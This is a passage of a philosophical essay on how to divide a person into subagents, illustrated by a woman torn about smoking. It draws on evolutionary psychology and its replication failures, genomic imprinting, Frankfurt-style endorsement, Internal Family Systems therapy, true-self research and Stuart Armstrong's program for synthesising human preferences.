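| Affiliation | making and keeping allies | rejection, loneliness, seeing friends | relying on other people's opinions |
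| Status | gaining respect | competition, success, rivals | wanting prestigious goods |
| Mate acquisition | attracting a partner | attractive people, romantic stories | in men, taking risks and standing out |
| Mate retention | keeping a partner | anniversaries, a possible rival | buying gifts, watching rivals |
| Kin care | looking after family | babies, relatives in trouble | giving without expecting a return |

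One argument for dividing a person by evolved function is that a single all-purpose system would have coped badly, because a good solution to one problem can make another worse. Talking to a stranger, for example, might lead to a friendship but might also lead to an infection. Robert Kurzban's *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010) defends a similar view, in which the mind is a collection of specialised modules that can hold contradictory beliefs, with no central self to reconcile them. A module in this sense is defined by what it does, and needn't occupy its own area of the brain.

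The subselves combine roughly by taking turns. The active one shapes what the person notices and prefers, so the same person can make opposite choices after different cues. Choices alone can't determine the number of subselves in a model like this, but here the number and the triggers come from a theory about ancestral problems. Anyone can write down that theory before looking at any choices, which is an advantage because the theory can then be shown to be wrong.

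The number seven is debatable, though. Griskevicius and Kenrick say that people can gain status through dominance, by overpowering others, or through prestige, which others give freely. These take such different skills that one could easily count them as two systems. Snakes and hostile strangers pose different problems too, but both activate self-protection. Hunger isn't on the list because it isn't a social problem.

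If we divide Ana this way, she has no part that evolved to want nicotine. Tobacco reached most of the world only about five hundred years ago, far too recently for natural selection to have produced a system for seeking it. Her smoking on the balcony might come from affiliation, her smoking after tense calls from self-protection or status, and her restraint in front of her niece from kin care. This is close to the account in which she has drives for calm, company and health. But this division leaves out the part that pays for a course to help her quit. Disease avoidance evolved to deal with infections, and none of the seven subselves is for keeping her healthy over the next thirty years.

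### Trying to activate the subselves

Psychologists have tested this theory by exposing people to a cue and seeing whether their choices change. In experiments that Griskevicius and Kenrick describe, people who had watched a crime programme were more attracted to products advertised as bestsellers, and less attracted to the same products advertised as unique. A romantic programme had the opposite effect. *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations* (Li, Kenrick and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which activating a mating motive removed men's loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

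Results like these would be good evidence for the subselves, because the theory predicts both the change and its direction. But other researchers have mostly failed to repeat them. *Romance, Risk, and Replication* (Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues, 2015) reports eight failed attempts to repeat the effects of romantic cues, with over 1,600 participants in total. It also reports an analysis of 43 published effects from 15 articles, in which the less precise studies tended to report larger effects. That pattern is a warning sign, because it appears when researchers publish only their successes or keep adjusting an analysis until it works.

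The largest of the eight studies had 650 participants and repeated one by Li and colleagues. Shanks and colleagues had preregistered it, recording their plan before they collected the data. The 222 people who saw a romantic prompt were about as loss averse as the 222 in the control group, among both men and women. The participants were loss averse overall, so the test could detect loss aversion. Other experiments had found that romantic prompts increased risk-taking by about 0.8 standard deviations, but replications with about three times as many people found no effect.

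Sundie, Kenrick and two colleagues replied that the effects depend on context. The original participants were mostly young students, and many of the studies had accepted only heterosexuals, while the replications included people up to age 60 and some who weren't heterosexual. They also argued that the apparent bias came from the choice of which published effects to analyse. Shanks and Vadillo (2019), in *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, answered that only 12 of the 235 participants in two of their experiments identified as homosexual, and that the results didn't change when they excluded either those 12 or the participants over 35.

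Shanks and Vadillo then reanalysed the 144 effects that their critics preferred. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.12 after correcting for selective publication. The corrected average is still statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is hard to interpret because the 144 include many effects that the original researchers expected not to find. The critics themselves analysed a smaller set and estimated that the studies had only a 37% chance of detecting the effects being tested, yet nearly all the reported results were positive. Shanks and Vadillo acknowledge one preregistered success, by Chiou and colleagues in 2017.

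Experiments with other cues have done little better:

- **Status.** Lazarevic, Wagge and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative registered replication of Griskevicius et al. (2010)*, had 3,774 people in six countries take part in a test of whether a story about status makes people choose environmentally friendly products. It had no effect. However, only one site checked whether the story made people want status, and it found a far smaller effect than the original researchers had (0.32 standard deviations instead of 3.69).
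- **Danger.** Dolan (2025), in *New psychology research challenges influential theory linking childhood poverty to risk-taking*, describes a replication with over 1,000 adults of a study that had used 71 students. After reading about violence and death, people who had grown up poor took slightly more financial risks than people who had grown up rich, but the difference was less than one choice in seven. They were no more impatient.
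- **Rivals.** Wang and Griskevicius (2014), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Relationships, and Rivals*, argued that women use luxury goods to signal to other women. When Tunca and Yanar repeated one of the experiments in 2020, they found a small effect in the opposite direction, with partners seeming more devoted when women used products that weren't designer goods.

The failures mainly count against the idea that a story or a photograph is enough to put a different subself in charge. Without that idea, there is much less evidence that the subselves take turns in everyday decisions. Even reliable effects could have been explained without subselves, because a single agent who gives safety more weight when frightened would also make different choices after a crime programme. The failures do not rule out evolved motives. A real attacker would surely change anyone's priorities, and *Fundamental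 Motives Illuminate a Broad Range of Individual and Cultural Variations*, a later review of the theory, keeps the same seven systems.

### Genes from each parent

Natural selection can favour different effects for different genes in the same body, which suggests a different way to divide a person. People inherit two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and their cells usually use both equally. But at about 200 known places in the genome, according to *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders* (2022), it matters which parent a copy came from. This effect, called genomic imprinting, comes from a chemical mark made in the egg or sperm that changes how much the cells use that copy and may silence it altogether.

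In Edge's *Genomic Imprinting*, the evolutionary biologist David Haig explains why imprinting might lead to conflict. Suppose a man can save three drowning half-brothers by giving up his own life. They have the same mother as him but different fathers. The table shows how many copies of one of his genes he would save, on average, for the one he would lose.

| Origin of his gene | Chance that each half-brother has a copy | Copies saved | Selection favours |
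|---|---|---|---|
| his mother | 1/2 | 1.5 | the sacrifice |
| his father | 0 | 0 | letting them drown |
| either, with no mark to show which | 1/4 | 0.75 | letting them drown |

More generally, suppose helping one such half-brother reduces the helper's reproductive success by C and increases the half-brother's by B. Selection on genes from the mother favours helping if B > 2C, and selection on genes from the father never does. If a gene's effect can't depend on which parent it came from, selection favours helping only if B > 4C.

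The same arithmetic applies to Ana's niece. If the niece's mother is Ana's full sister, the condition is B > 4C for genes from either of Ana's parents, so there is no conflict. If the two women share only a mother, the condition is still B > 4C for Ana's maternal genes, but selection on her paternal genes would favour no help at all. Haig points out in *Kinship asymmetries and the divided self* that the effects of imprinted genes evolved in response to patterns of relatedness in ancestral groups, so this doesn't mean that Ana's genes respond to her own family tree.

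Genetic interests conflict when different effects would help different genes to spread. Such a conflict doesn't imply that anyone has two sets of aims. Haig nevertheless describes the result as "different agents within the self" with different measures of fitness. Trivers, another evolutionary biologist, goes further, writing that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

*Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* (2017) describes how a conflict between the two copies of a single gene should end. If the gene's product increases some trait, such as bravery, selection raises the output of the copy that benefits from more bravery and lowers the output of the other until it falls silent. That gene then has no remaining conflict that a person could feel as being torn. At a gene whose product reduces bravery, the opposite copy falls silent, so a conflict could persist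 between different genes.

In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, Spurrett concludes that genetic conflict doesn't predict that people will be inconsistent, and probably doesn't predict inner agents that represent each parent's genes. He finds it more plausible that such conflict turns existing systems into proxies. For example, paternal genes might strengthen a child's appetite, because a child who takes more from its mother leaves less for her children by other men. The appetite would help spread paternal genes, but it would be directed only at food.

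Researchers disagree about why imprinting evolved. *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* (2015) defends the kinship theory against the view that imprinting evolved to coordinate mothers with their offspring, and *Epigenetics, human imprintome, and chronic diseases* (2025) lists several competing theories.

Even if Haig is right, evolutionary function gives different divisions at different levels of selection. Selection on whole organisms suggests treating a person as one agent that promotes its inclusive fitness, or as seven subselves that each handle part of that task. Selection on genes splits one of those seven, kin care, into a maternal and a paternal side. Haig also mentions conflicts between the sex chromosomes and the other chromosomes, and between genes in the nucleus and genes in the mitochondria. Neander's definition seems to favour the organism, because it refers to the fitness of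 ancestors, while Millikan's seems to allow both levels. Evolutionary history alone doesn't settle which level to use when counting the parts of a person.

### A mathematician, a couple and a duplicate

Suppose Tom spends most evenings on number theory and shows his work to nobody. None of the seven subselves is for mathematics. The closest is the status subself, but Tom would gain more status by publishing his proofs. A defender of the theory could say that his status subself is malfunctioning. The theory's ability to distinguish a part that is failing at its task from a part that has a different task then becomes a weakness, because a defender can describe almost any unexpected interest as a failure of some evolved part.

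Millikan's theory has a better answer. If a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, the shade still has a function, which it derives from the mechanism that matches the animal's skin to its background. Similarly, if human curiosity evolved to interest people in whatever they can learn about, Tom's love of mathematics could derive a function from it. But that function would presumably be something like gaining useful knowledge, whereas Tom may love number theory partly because it is useless.

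Contraception shows most clearly how a part's function can differ from its aim. Sexual desire spread because it led to children, but a couple who use contraception want sex without a child. Someone who tried to help the couple's desire do what it evolved to do would hide their pills, and it is hard to see how this would help any part of either person.

Griskevicius and Kenrick seem to blur the difference between what a desire evolved to do and what a person wants when they describe a man who buys a sports car. He likes the leather and the acceleration, and they say he is also unconsciously motivated to attract a mate. He may be, but the advantage of attracting mates might only explain why men like such cars, without being a second thing he wants. In that case, he could sincerely deny that he bought the car to attract a mate, and he would be right.

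Armstrong and Mindermann reject the same step in a related proposal. That proposal treats apparent biases as the best use of limited thinking in ancestral environments, which could help specify a person's planner. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

A more fanciful objection comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact duplicate of him by chance. A duplicate of Ana made this way would crave cigarettes and throw them away on Sundays. But she would have no ancestors, so her traits would have no proper functions and she would have no parts. Millikan accepts this sort of conclusion. She thinks the concept of function is for explaining things that have real histories, and that intuitions about impossible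 coincidences are a poor guide to it.

That defence is reasonable for a concept in biology but less convincing for a criterion for dividing people. If the duplicate asked Ana's friend for a cigarette at the wedding, the friend would face the same problem as with Ana. History therefore seems to be evidence about which parts a person has, rather than what makes something a part.

### Using history only for the boundaries

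Defenders of evolutionary function can give up the claim that a part's function is its aim. They can use function only to divide a person into parts, and find each part's aims by other means, such as interventions. Sexual desire would then count as one part because it evolved as a unit, but its aims might be pleasure and closeness rather than having children. Spurrett's proxies fit this approach well, since an appetite can aim at food whichever genes it helps to spread.

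This version avoids the mistake about contraception but loses most of what made evolutionary history attractive. Natural selection acts on what animals do. An animal that wanted food and planned well would have eaten the same meals, and left the same number of descendants, as one that hated food and planned in exactly the opposite way, so selection can't have favoured either. Evolutionary history shows that hunger is for getting food, but it rules out the reversed account only if we also assume that a part wants what it evolved to achieve. That assumption is almost certainly right for hunger but wrong for the couple's desire, and their evolutionary history is the same whether or not they want children.

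## What the person endorses on reflection

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, after consideration, of one of their own motives. Ana could be asked which of her motives are her own. If she says that she stands behind her wish to stop smoking, but that the craving feels like something that happens to her, a defender of this criterion would assign the wish and the craving to different subagents.

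If a brain scan or an evolutionary history determines how Ana is divided, she has no more say in the division than a stranger has. That seems wrong when other people will act on it. Suppose her friend refuses to give her the packet at the wedding because only the craver is asking for it. The friend has decided that the request doesn't come from Ana. Ana surely has a better claim than anyone else to make that decision, because the parts are hers and she has to live with what people do about them.

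Ana could have this authority because she has observed her own mind, or because she is entitled to decide how to divide it. People are often wrong about why they did something, which is a reason to doubt Ana's report of how many parts she has, but it doesn't weaken her claim to decide. Her decision is little help in predicting what she will do, though, because she can disown her craving completely and still smoke at the wedding. Endorsement therefore looks more promising as a guide to helping people than as a guide to what they will do.

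### Desires, values and plans

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt sorted desires into levels. Wanting to smoke is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of that desire is a second-order one. The second-order desires that matter most to him are volitions. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that actually moves one to act.

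Frankfurt compared three addicts who may have the same craving and take the drug equally often. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to determine what he does, and Frankfurt thought this addict could truthfully say that the force moving him isn't his own. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The wanton has two desires and doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt's account divides the unwilling addict into himself and an outside force but leaves the willing addict whole, even if a brain scan couldn't distinguish their cravings. Ana, who pays for a course and throws away packets, is closest to the unwilling addict.

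Frankfurt later described an ideal of wholeheartedness, in which a person sides with a desire and has no inclination to change that. Someone who half wants to be a smoker, and is ambivalent about that too, hasn't settled on a side, so neither side can be taken as what the whole person wants. Frankfurt also distinguished two kinds of conflict. In the first, two desires compete, as when Ana wants to hear her niece's concert and to help her colleague on the same evening. She wants to keep both desires and only has to rank them. In the second, a person wants to exclude a desire from the ranking altogether, as Ana does with her craving. On this view, she can feel badly torn about the evening without being more than one agent.

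Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), distinguished wanting something from valuing it. In his account, a person acts unfreely when their own motivation keeps them from getting what they most value. In one of his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. The urge is separate from her simply because she sees nothing good in acting on it, whether or not she also has desires about her desires. Watson thus separates what people judge worth doing from whatever else moves them. He later conceded that this is too simple, since people sometimes wholeheartedly do things that they don't think are best.

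Michael Bratman's theory, as Ally describes it in *Action, Reason and Will*, adds intentions to the usual desires and beliefs, and treats them as parts of plans that coordinate what a person does and constrain their later reasoning. Ana's values may leave open whether to quit suddenly or gradually, and a decision settles it. Bratman locates a person's standpoint in their policies about which desires to treat as reasons. If Ana has a policy of giving her craving no weight, the craving falls outside her standpoint. This helps explain why Ana on Sunday might speak for Ana on Monday, since her policy lasts all week and other arrangements depend on it, while a craving passes within the hour.

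All three philosophers would say that the craving is not part of Ana as she is now. They would disagree if she still judged smoking to be bad for her but no longer minded being a smoker and had no plan to stop. Watson's original account would still exclude the craving, Frankfurt's would include it, and on Bratman's she would have no policy that excludes it.

### Siding with a part and recognising a division

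Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman ask which motives a person endorses. This is a separate question from whether the person recognises a proposed division. Ana can endorse her wish to stop and still think it silly to divide her into a planner and a craver. She can also recognise both in herself and refuse to side with either.

Knowing which side Ana takes does little to help us choose among decompositions, because her choice fits all three accounts of her. If she is one agent with poor foresight, she is siding with her considered view of her own interests. If she is a planner and a craver, she is siding with the planner. If she has drives for calm, company and health, she wants health to have more weight. Her friend learns what Ana wants to do but not how many parts she has, because what Frankfurt calls an outside force could be one craver or a dozen habits.

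The friend could describe the three accounts to Ana and ask which one fits. She might say that the balcony was always about the company, which would favour the three drives. But her answer is also behaviour, so the sign-reversed version of Ana would give it too. It counts as evidence only if we assume that people's considered statements about themselves are roughly right. Armstrong's formal use of meta-preferences needs a similar assumption.

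### A therapy that depends on recognition

Internal Family Systems (IFS) is a form of psychotherapy in which clients get to know their parts. Richard Schwartz developed it in the 1980s after working with young people with bulimia. McAllen (2025), in *The Rapid and Dubious Rise of the Internet’s New Favorite Therapy*, reports that his patients described an inner critic that attacked them, a part that then felt worthless and lonely, and a binge that came to the rescue. IFS therapists call the hurt parts exiles. Other parts, called managers, try to keep the hurt out of sight, and parts called firefighters step in when it breaks through.

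An IFS therapist might divide Ana in a fourth way, treating her smoking as a firefighter, her Sunday ritual as a manager, and some old fear that tense calls stir up as an exile. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* describes the mind in IFS as an ecology of "no bad parts", each with its own motivations. The therapist would therefore try to befriend the part of Ana that smokes, whereas Frankfurt's account treats the craving as foreign to her.

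In IFS, a person also has a core called Self, distinct from all the parts. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) explains how a therapist looks for it. The client attends to a part and notices their attitude towards it. If Ana feels disgusted by the smoker, the disgust may be another part, so the therapist turns to the disgust. They repeat this until compassionate understanding emerges.

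The method leaves little room for a client to reject the division. When McAllen told Schwartz in an interview that she was sceptical of IFS, he addressed her scepticism as a part and asked her to find it in her body. If Ana's objection to having parts can be treated as another part, her failure to recognise them no longer counts against the theory, and her agreement is weaker evidence for it.

People who do recognise their parts also report very different things. Schwartz insists that parts are neither imaginary nor metaphors. A therapist quoted in *What Is Going On In IFS?* knows a man who visits his former exiles every day as if they were neighbours. That man's friend experiences himself as a single ball of clay, pinches off a part when he needs to work with it, and then rolls it back in. The first man's parts seem to have lasting boundaries, while his friend's have them only during the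 exercise. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene warn in *Internal Family Systems* (2024) that it could be dangerous for some clients when therapists tell them what to call their parts.

Trials haven't shown that dividing a person into parts is what helps. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to an IFS programme or a nature-based stress reduction programme. Each programme had 16 weekly group sessions and eight individual ones. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The IFS patients did, however, attend more sessions and report more satisfaction. With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference. According to the IFS Institute's *New Research Milestone*,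 the institute's non-profit partner funded the trial and the research team worked independently.

Ally and colleagues enrolled 30 patients in the same programme, and 24 completed the study. Self-compassion rose and symptoms fell, but there was no comparison group. The American Psychological Association told McAllen that it can't make a recommendation about the effectiveness of IFS without much more research. Brownstone and colleagues add that existing studies have excluded people with psychosis, for whom splitting the self into parts might be disorganising, and that former clients have sued practitioners over false memories. The IFS Institute's *Response to New York Magazine Article* defends the therapy as effective, with a growing evidence base and tens of thousands of clients.

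Even a clear success would show only that the therapy helps, and it could help even if the parts it describes are a useful fiction. If Ana smokes less after months of talking to a "firefighter" part of herself, that part may have existed all along, or she may have found a kinder way to think about her cravings.

### Who endorses the endorser?

Frankfurt gives second-order volitions a special link to the person, but they are desires too. If Ana's wish to smoke needs her approval before it counts as hers, her wish to be rid of it would seem to need approval as well, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to one of their desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's reply that this is arbitrary, because it just means refusing to go any higher. Frankfurt accepted that his account had been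 "terribly obscure".

Frankfurt's solution was wholeheartedness, which means being satisfied with a desire. It ends the series without another act of approval, because satisfaction only requires having no tendency to change how things stand. Bratman objected that people can reach that state through exhaustion or depression. If Ana stopped resisting her craving after a tenth failed attempt to quit, she might be satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, but it would be odd to conclude that the craving had become her own. Scanlon also noticed that over twenty-five years Frankfurt's emphasis moved from which desires belong to a person towards an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness could be healthy without showing where one part ends and another begins. Its value as an ideal is also disputed, and *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that it has a substantial drawback.

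Watson and Bratman avoid the endless series of levels, but they still have to explain why values or plans have authority over a person's other motives. Watson can say that judging something good is already taking a stand on it. That seems right about Ana's considered views but less convincing about views she absorbed as a child and never examined. Bratman can say that policies help hold a life together over time. That makes them important, but a policy of never seeing a doctor can also organise someone's life for decades.

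The part of Ana that reflects may also be one of the subagents. Ana does most of her reflecting on Sunday evenings, when she doesn't want a cigarette. If she contains a planner and a craver, the planner signs up for courses and answers her friend's questions, and the craver is never in charge at those times. Asking Ana on Sunday which part is really her may therefore favor the planner, because the planner would be the one answering.

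IFS therapists try to guard against this by checking whether the observing voice is itself a part. They judge this by whether the voice sounds calm, curious and compassionate. A patient planner that had learned to speak kindly about the craver might pass this test. An angry voice would fail even if it were right. Using this test therefore means assuming that some states of mind deserve more trust than others.

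Ana's friend could instead ask her the same question at different times. If Ana says while smoking after a terrible call that she wishes she didn't want the cigarette, she endorses her Sunday resolutions at other times too. If she says those resolutions belong to a prig who ruins her evenings, her answers conflict. Her friend could give Sunday's answer more weight because Ana thinks more clearly then, but the planner would give the same reason, so it isn't neutral.

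### Endorsement with the wrong history

A hypnotist could make Ana approve of her craving, and years of advertising might do it more slowly. Some people also adapt to what they can't change. If Ana saw no chance of getting a quieter job, she might come to think of herself as a nervous person who needs cigarettes, and endorse a division that treats her nerves as a permanent part of her. Some people with anorexia tell interviewers that the illness is part of who they are, but the illness may have shaped that answer.

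A person can also like a division because it is convenient. The Institute for Creative Mindfulness' *Therapy is Not a Science* objects to a magazine article in which critics of IFS suggested that some patients feel relief because the therapy shifts responsibility for their actions. If a firefighter smoked the cigarette, Ana needn't feel that she broke her promise. Her relief would give her a motive to recognise the firefighter whether or not it existed.

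A common reply is that endorsement counts only if the person would still stand by it after learning where it came from. This test would rule out many endorsements produced by a hypnotist, because most people would be appalled to learn of the hypnosis. It helps less when the influence was thorough, since a good enough hypnotist would also make Ana approve of the hypnosis. The test also can't require values that nobody else influenced, because Ana's love for her niece grew out of family visits she didn't choose, and she would stand by it.

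Even without manipulation, reflection can lead to different conclusions. Suppose Ana compares her three accounts two at a time, keeping whichever seems truer. The planner and the craver seem truer than poor foresight, because she feels the struggle every Sunday. Poor foresight seems truer than the three drives, because each week she really does expect to stop. But the three drives seem truer than the planner and the craver, because only they explain the balcony. The account she ends up with depends only on the order in which she compares them.

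| Compared first | Winner | Compared next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner and craver, poor foresight | planner and craver | three drives | three drives |
| poor foresight, three drives | poor foresight | planner and craver | planner and craver |
| three drives, planner and craver | three drives | poor foresight | poor foresight |

Ana ends up endorsing whichever account she considers last, so a therapist, an economist and a friend could each get her sincere agreement by saving their favourite explanation for the end. She could avoid this by considering all three accounts together, but then she would need to decide how much weight to give the struggle, the hopeful expectations and the balcony, and her comparisons don't determine those weights.

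### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner, and his conscience torments him. He sets out to give Jim up, but when two men ask about the person on his raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do right.

Watson's account identifies Huck with his conscience, because his conscience reflects his judgements about right and wrong. Frankfurt's seems to do the same, at least while Huck wishes he had the nerve to turn Jim in. His sympathy then counts as an obstacle, much like Ana's craving. Yet most readers think his sympathy is the better part of him and shows more of who he is. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit for it, because he is responding to Jim as a person even though he couldn't state this as a reason. She and Timothy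 Schroeder proposed that a motive is a person's own to the extent that it fits with the rest of their beliefs and desires, so a deep motive can be someone's own without their approval.

Bratman can point to a little more in the story. After lying to the men, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. That is a policy of sorts, and it no longer excludes his sympathy. But he adopts it after the lie, and a theory on which the sympathy becomes his own only at that point seems to miss what was admirable about him.

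Defenders of endorsement can reply that the better part of a person needn't be the part that represents who they are. If a cruel person had a passing kind impulse and rejected it, we could welcome the impulse without thinking it showed who they really were. This reply is fair, but it gives up some of the authority that made endorsement attractive, because someone who wanted to help Huck would have good reason to strengthen his sympathy against his own considered judgement.

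### Where observers look for the true self

Readers might think that sympathy is the real Huck simply because they approve of it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to judge strangers this way. In their first experiment, 130 participants read about people whose behavior had changed. They said whether each change came from the person's "true self", from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. Participants were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was morally good.

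Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans, who each read about four good changes, four bad and four neutral. On average they attributed 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral to the true self. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.20, down from 0.39 in the original experiment. One story, about alcoholism, is close to Ana's situation. In that story, 267 of 408 participants attributed a change for the better to the true self, but only 139 of 395 attributed a change for the worse to it.

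The tendency has limits. Participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, a story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference, and one about a boss showed the reverse. But the tendency doesn't seem to be limited to one group. Lee and Feldman cite work by De Freitas and colleagues, who examined culture and misanthropy and found a consistent tendency to see the true self as good. They also cite a study that found this tendency across age groups.

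Newman and colleagues' second experiment, with 201 participants, tested whether observers use their own values to judge a person's true self. Some changes were towards liberal values, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and others towards conservative values, such as from atheist to religious. Lee and Feldman's participants rated from 1 to 9 how much each change was due to the true self emerging.

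| | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in the changes they favoured. The effect was much larger than in the original experiment (0.35 compared with 0.04). Conservatives also gave the liberal changes fairly high ratings, perhaps because these included a greedy person becoming generous, which hardly anyone would oppose.

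In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (2024), Joshua Knobe, one of the original researchers, uses a version of Frankfurt's addict to argue that second-order desires don't determine what people count as someone's true self. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people would say that the craving isn't part of her true self. But if she were repelled by heroin and wished she weren't, because all her friends use it, people would still tend to count the aversion as part of her true self. Knobe also describes a student whose urges draw her to one subject while her considered judgement favours another. He reports that when nothing good or bad is at stake, most people see more of her true self in the urges.

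Knobe's cases weaken one argument for endorsement. The unwilling addict may seem separate from the craving mainly because observers think that heroin is bad. A defender can answer that Frankfurt was asking which motives have authority for a person, and that a survey of observers can't settle this. The experiments still give Ana's friend a reason to be cautious. A friend who hates smoking will probably identify the real Ana with her wish to stop, whatever Ana says, while a friend who smokes may identify her with a different motive.

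### Full information and unlimited time

Many philosophers try to improve the endorsement criterion by asking what a person would endorse under better conditions. Peter Railton proposed in *Moral Realism* (1986) that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. This proposal handles some of the hard cases well. A fully informed Huck would know that what he had learned about slavery was false, and would probably side with his sympathy. A fully informed Ana would know whether an advertiser had shaped her approval of smoking, and would have no false beliefs about how easily she could stop.

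Facts can correct a mistake about how to get something, but they may not resolve a conflict between things that Ana wants for their own sake. Even if she knew exactly how much each cigarette shortens her life, she would still have to decide how much the company on the balcony matters to her. The facts also wouldn't single out one division of her into subagents. With unlimited time, Ana would learn about every division that reproduces her behaviour, including the strange ones, and would see that they fit equally well.

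It is also unclear who would do the reflecting. To know vividly what every life is like, Ana would have to experience some that would change her, such as years of heroin addiction or religious devotion. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no one could appreciate all these lives as the people living them do, because the traits needed to appreciate one can prevent someone from appreciating another. Anyone who could might have so little in common with Ana that their approval of a division would carry no more authority for her than a stranger's.

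The procedure must specify many other details, such as the order in which she learns things, how much she values consistency, and when she stops. Unlimited time doesn't provide a stopping point, because she could always check her last conclusion once more. The actual Ana may be as undecided about which procedure to use as she is about smoking, and if she did choose one, she could choose badly. Letting the idealised Ana choose is circular, because she is the result of the procedure. Her approval of the procedure isn't enough to justify it either, because a sufficiently thorough indoctrination would also produce someone who approved of it.

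Different procedures may still agree on a good deal. If a hundred versions of Ana each reflected in a different but reasonable way, perhaps 97 would want to stop smoking, and her friend could then be fairly confident about which side to take. But 45 of the hundred might recognise a planner and a craver, 35 the three drives, and 20 a single agent with poor foresight. Idealised reflection would then have settled what Ana wants to do about cigarettes, but not how to divide her. Even the agreement among the 97 depends on which ways of reflecting count as reasonable, and someone has to decide that first.

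## Armstrong's program of normative assumptions and meta-preferences

A judgement about which ways of reflecting are reasonable is what Stuart Armstrong calls a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as a preference, or as rational, that observation alone can't supply. He thinks every method of finding out what a person wants depends on at least one such assumption, and that it is better to make them openly. Observers need these assumptions because, as he and Mindermann proved, a person's behaviour is also consistent with their wanting the opposite of what they seem to want and pursuing it irrationally, and choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule this out.

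A normative assumption can be simple and still rule out a lot. In one of Armstrong's examples, someone who takes a sword may want it, or may hate it and be perversely bad at avoiding it. If we assume that people are right when they express regret, and this person's actions keep matching what they say afterwards, then they probably wanted the sword and acted sensibly. They could still be sensible about some decisions and perverse about others, but a planner like that takes longer to describe, so a preference for short descriptions becomes useful once we make the assumption about regret. Armstrong adds that this assumption isn't correct or incorrect in itself, because no observation could establish it.

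Some assumptions are still better than others. In a discussion under *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an early version of his program, Armstrong takes hope from how much people agree about what is irrational. Nearly everyone thinks that letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate is a bias rather than a preference, and that people are less rational when drunk (though drink can also suppress an irrational shyness). But people seem to disagree about cases like Ana's. Some would see her cigarette after a tense call as a lapse, and others as a pleasure she considers worth the downsides.

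### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong's central assumption is that people's preferences are in their mental models, the small pictures of possible situations they form when they think "that would be embarrassing" or "I'd rather go with her than alone". In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he argues that both choices and statements can mislead an observer, but that people who lie about what they want generally know it, because what they say differs from what they are modelling. He says explicitly that this assumption about preferences is a choice rather than a discovery, and that nothing about the universe requires anyone to make it.

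The assumption avoids the theorem about planners and rewards because a mental model is a feature of the brain, not of behaviour. It also means that two people could behave identically in every situation but want different things.

Armstrong motivates his approach with a story about evolution that he says isn't accurate. Newly hatched turtles crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land, and they can do this without preferring the sea. An animal that plans, however, has to imagine the results of its actions and rank them, so preferences begin with planning. On this view, an animal's aim is whatever it ranks highest in its model, even if natural selection favoured something else, as when a couple uses contraception.

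### One-step hypotheticals

In June 2019 Armstrong published version 0.9 of a research agenda for turning one person's preferences at roughly one moment into a single utility function. He wanted an artificial intelligence (AI) to be able to act on that function, but most of the agenda is about the person.

Armstrong's program starts from partial preferences, which compare two situations within a mental model along one dimension and leave everything else the same. Examples are wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugger. Partial preferences turned out to be hard to define precisely. Armstrong first split the variables in a model into a foreground and a background, and required one foreground to be better than the other whatever the background was. For example, a world with a chocolate ice cream is better than an otherwise identical world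 with a kick in the groin. In *Toy model piece #4* he lists this as a failed attempt. One difficulty is that the requirement is too strong, since in some backgrounds the ice cream might be poisoned.

These preferences are much smaller than subagents. Ana might have hundreds about cigarettes alone. Something like a subagent appears only when one groups the preferences, and the rest of the agenda amounts to a rule for combining the groups.

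At any moment, a person has few of their preferences in mind, so Armstrong includes those they would form if something prompted them. *One-step hypothetical preferences* describes the prompt as a short intervention, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that makes a person imagine a situation and judge it, even if they don't answer. The prompt must be the first one within a short period, perhaps a week. Nobody could ask Ana every possible question under those conditions, so an AI would have to estimate how she would react.

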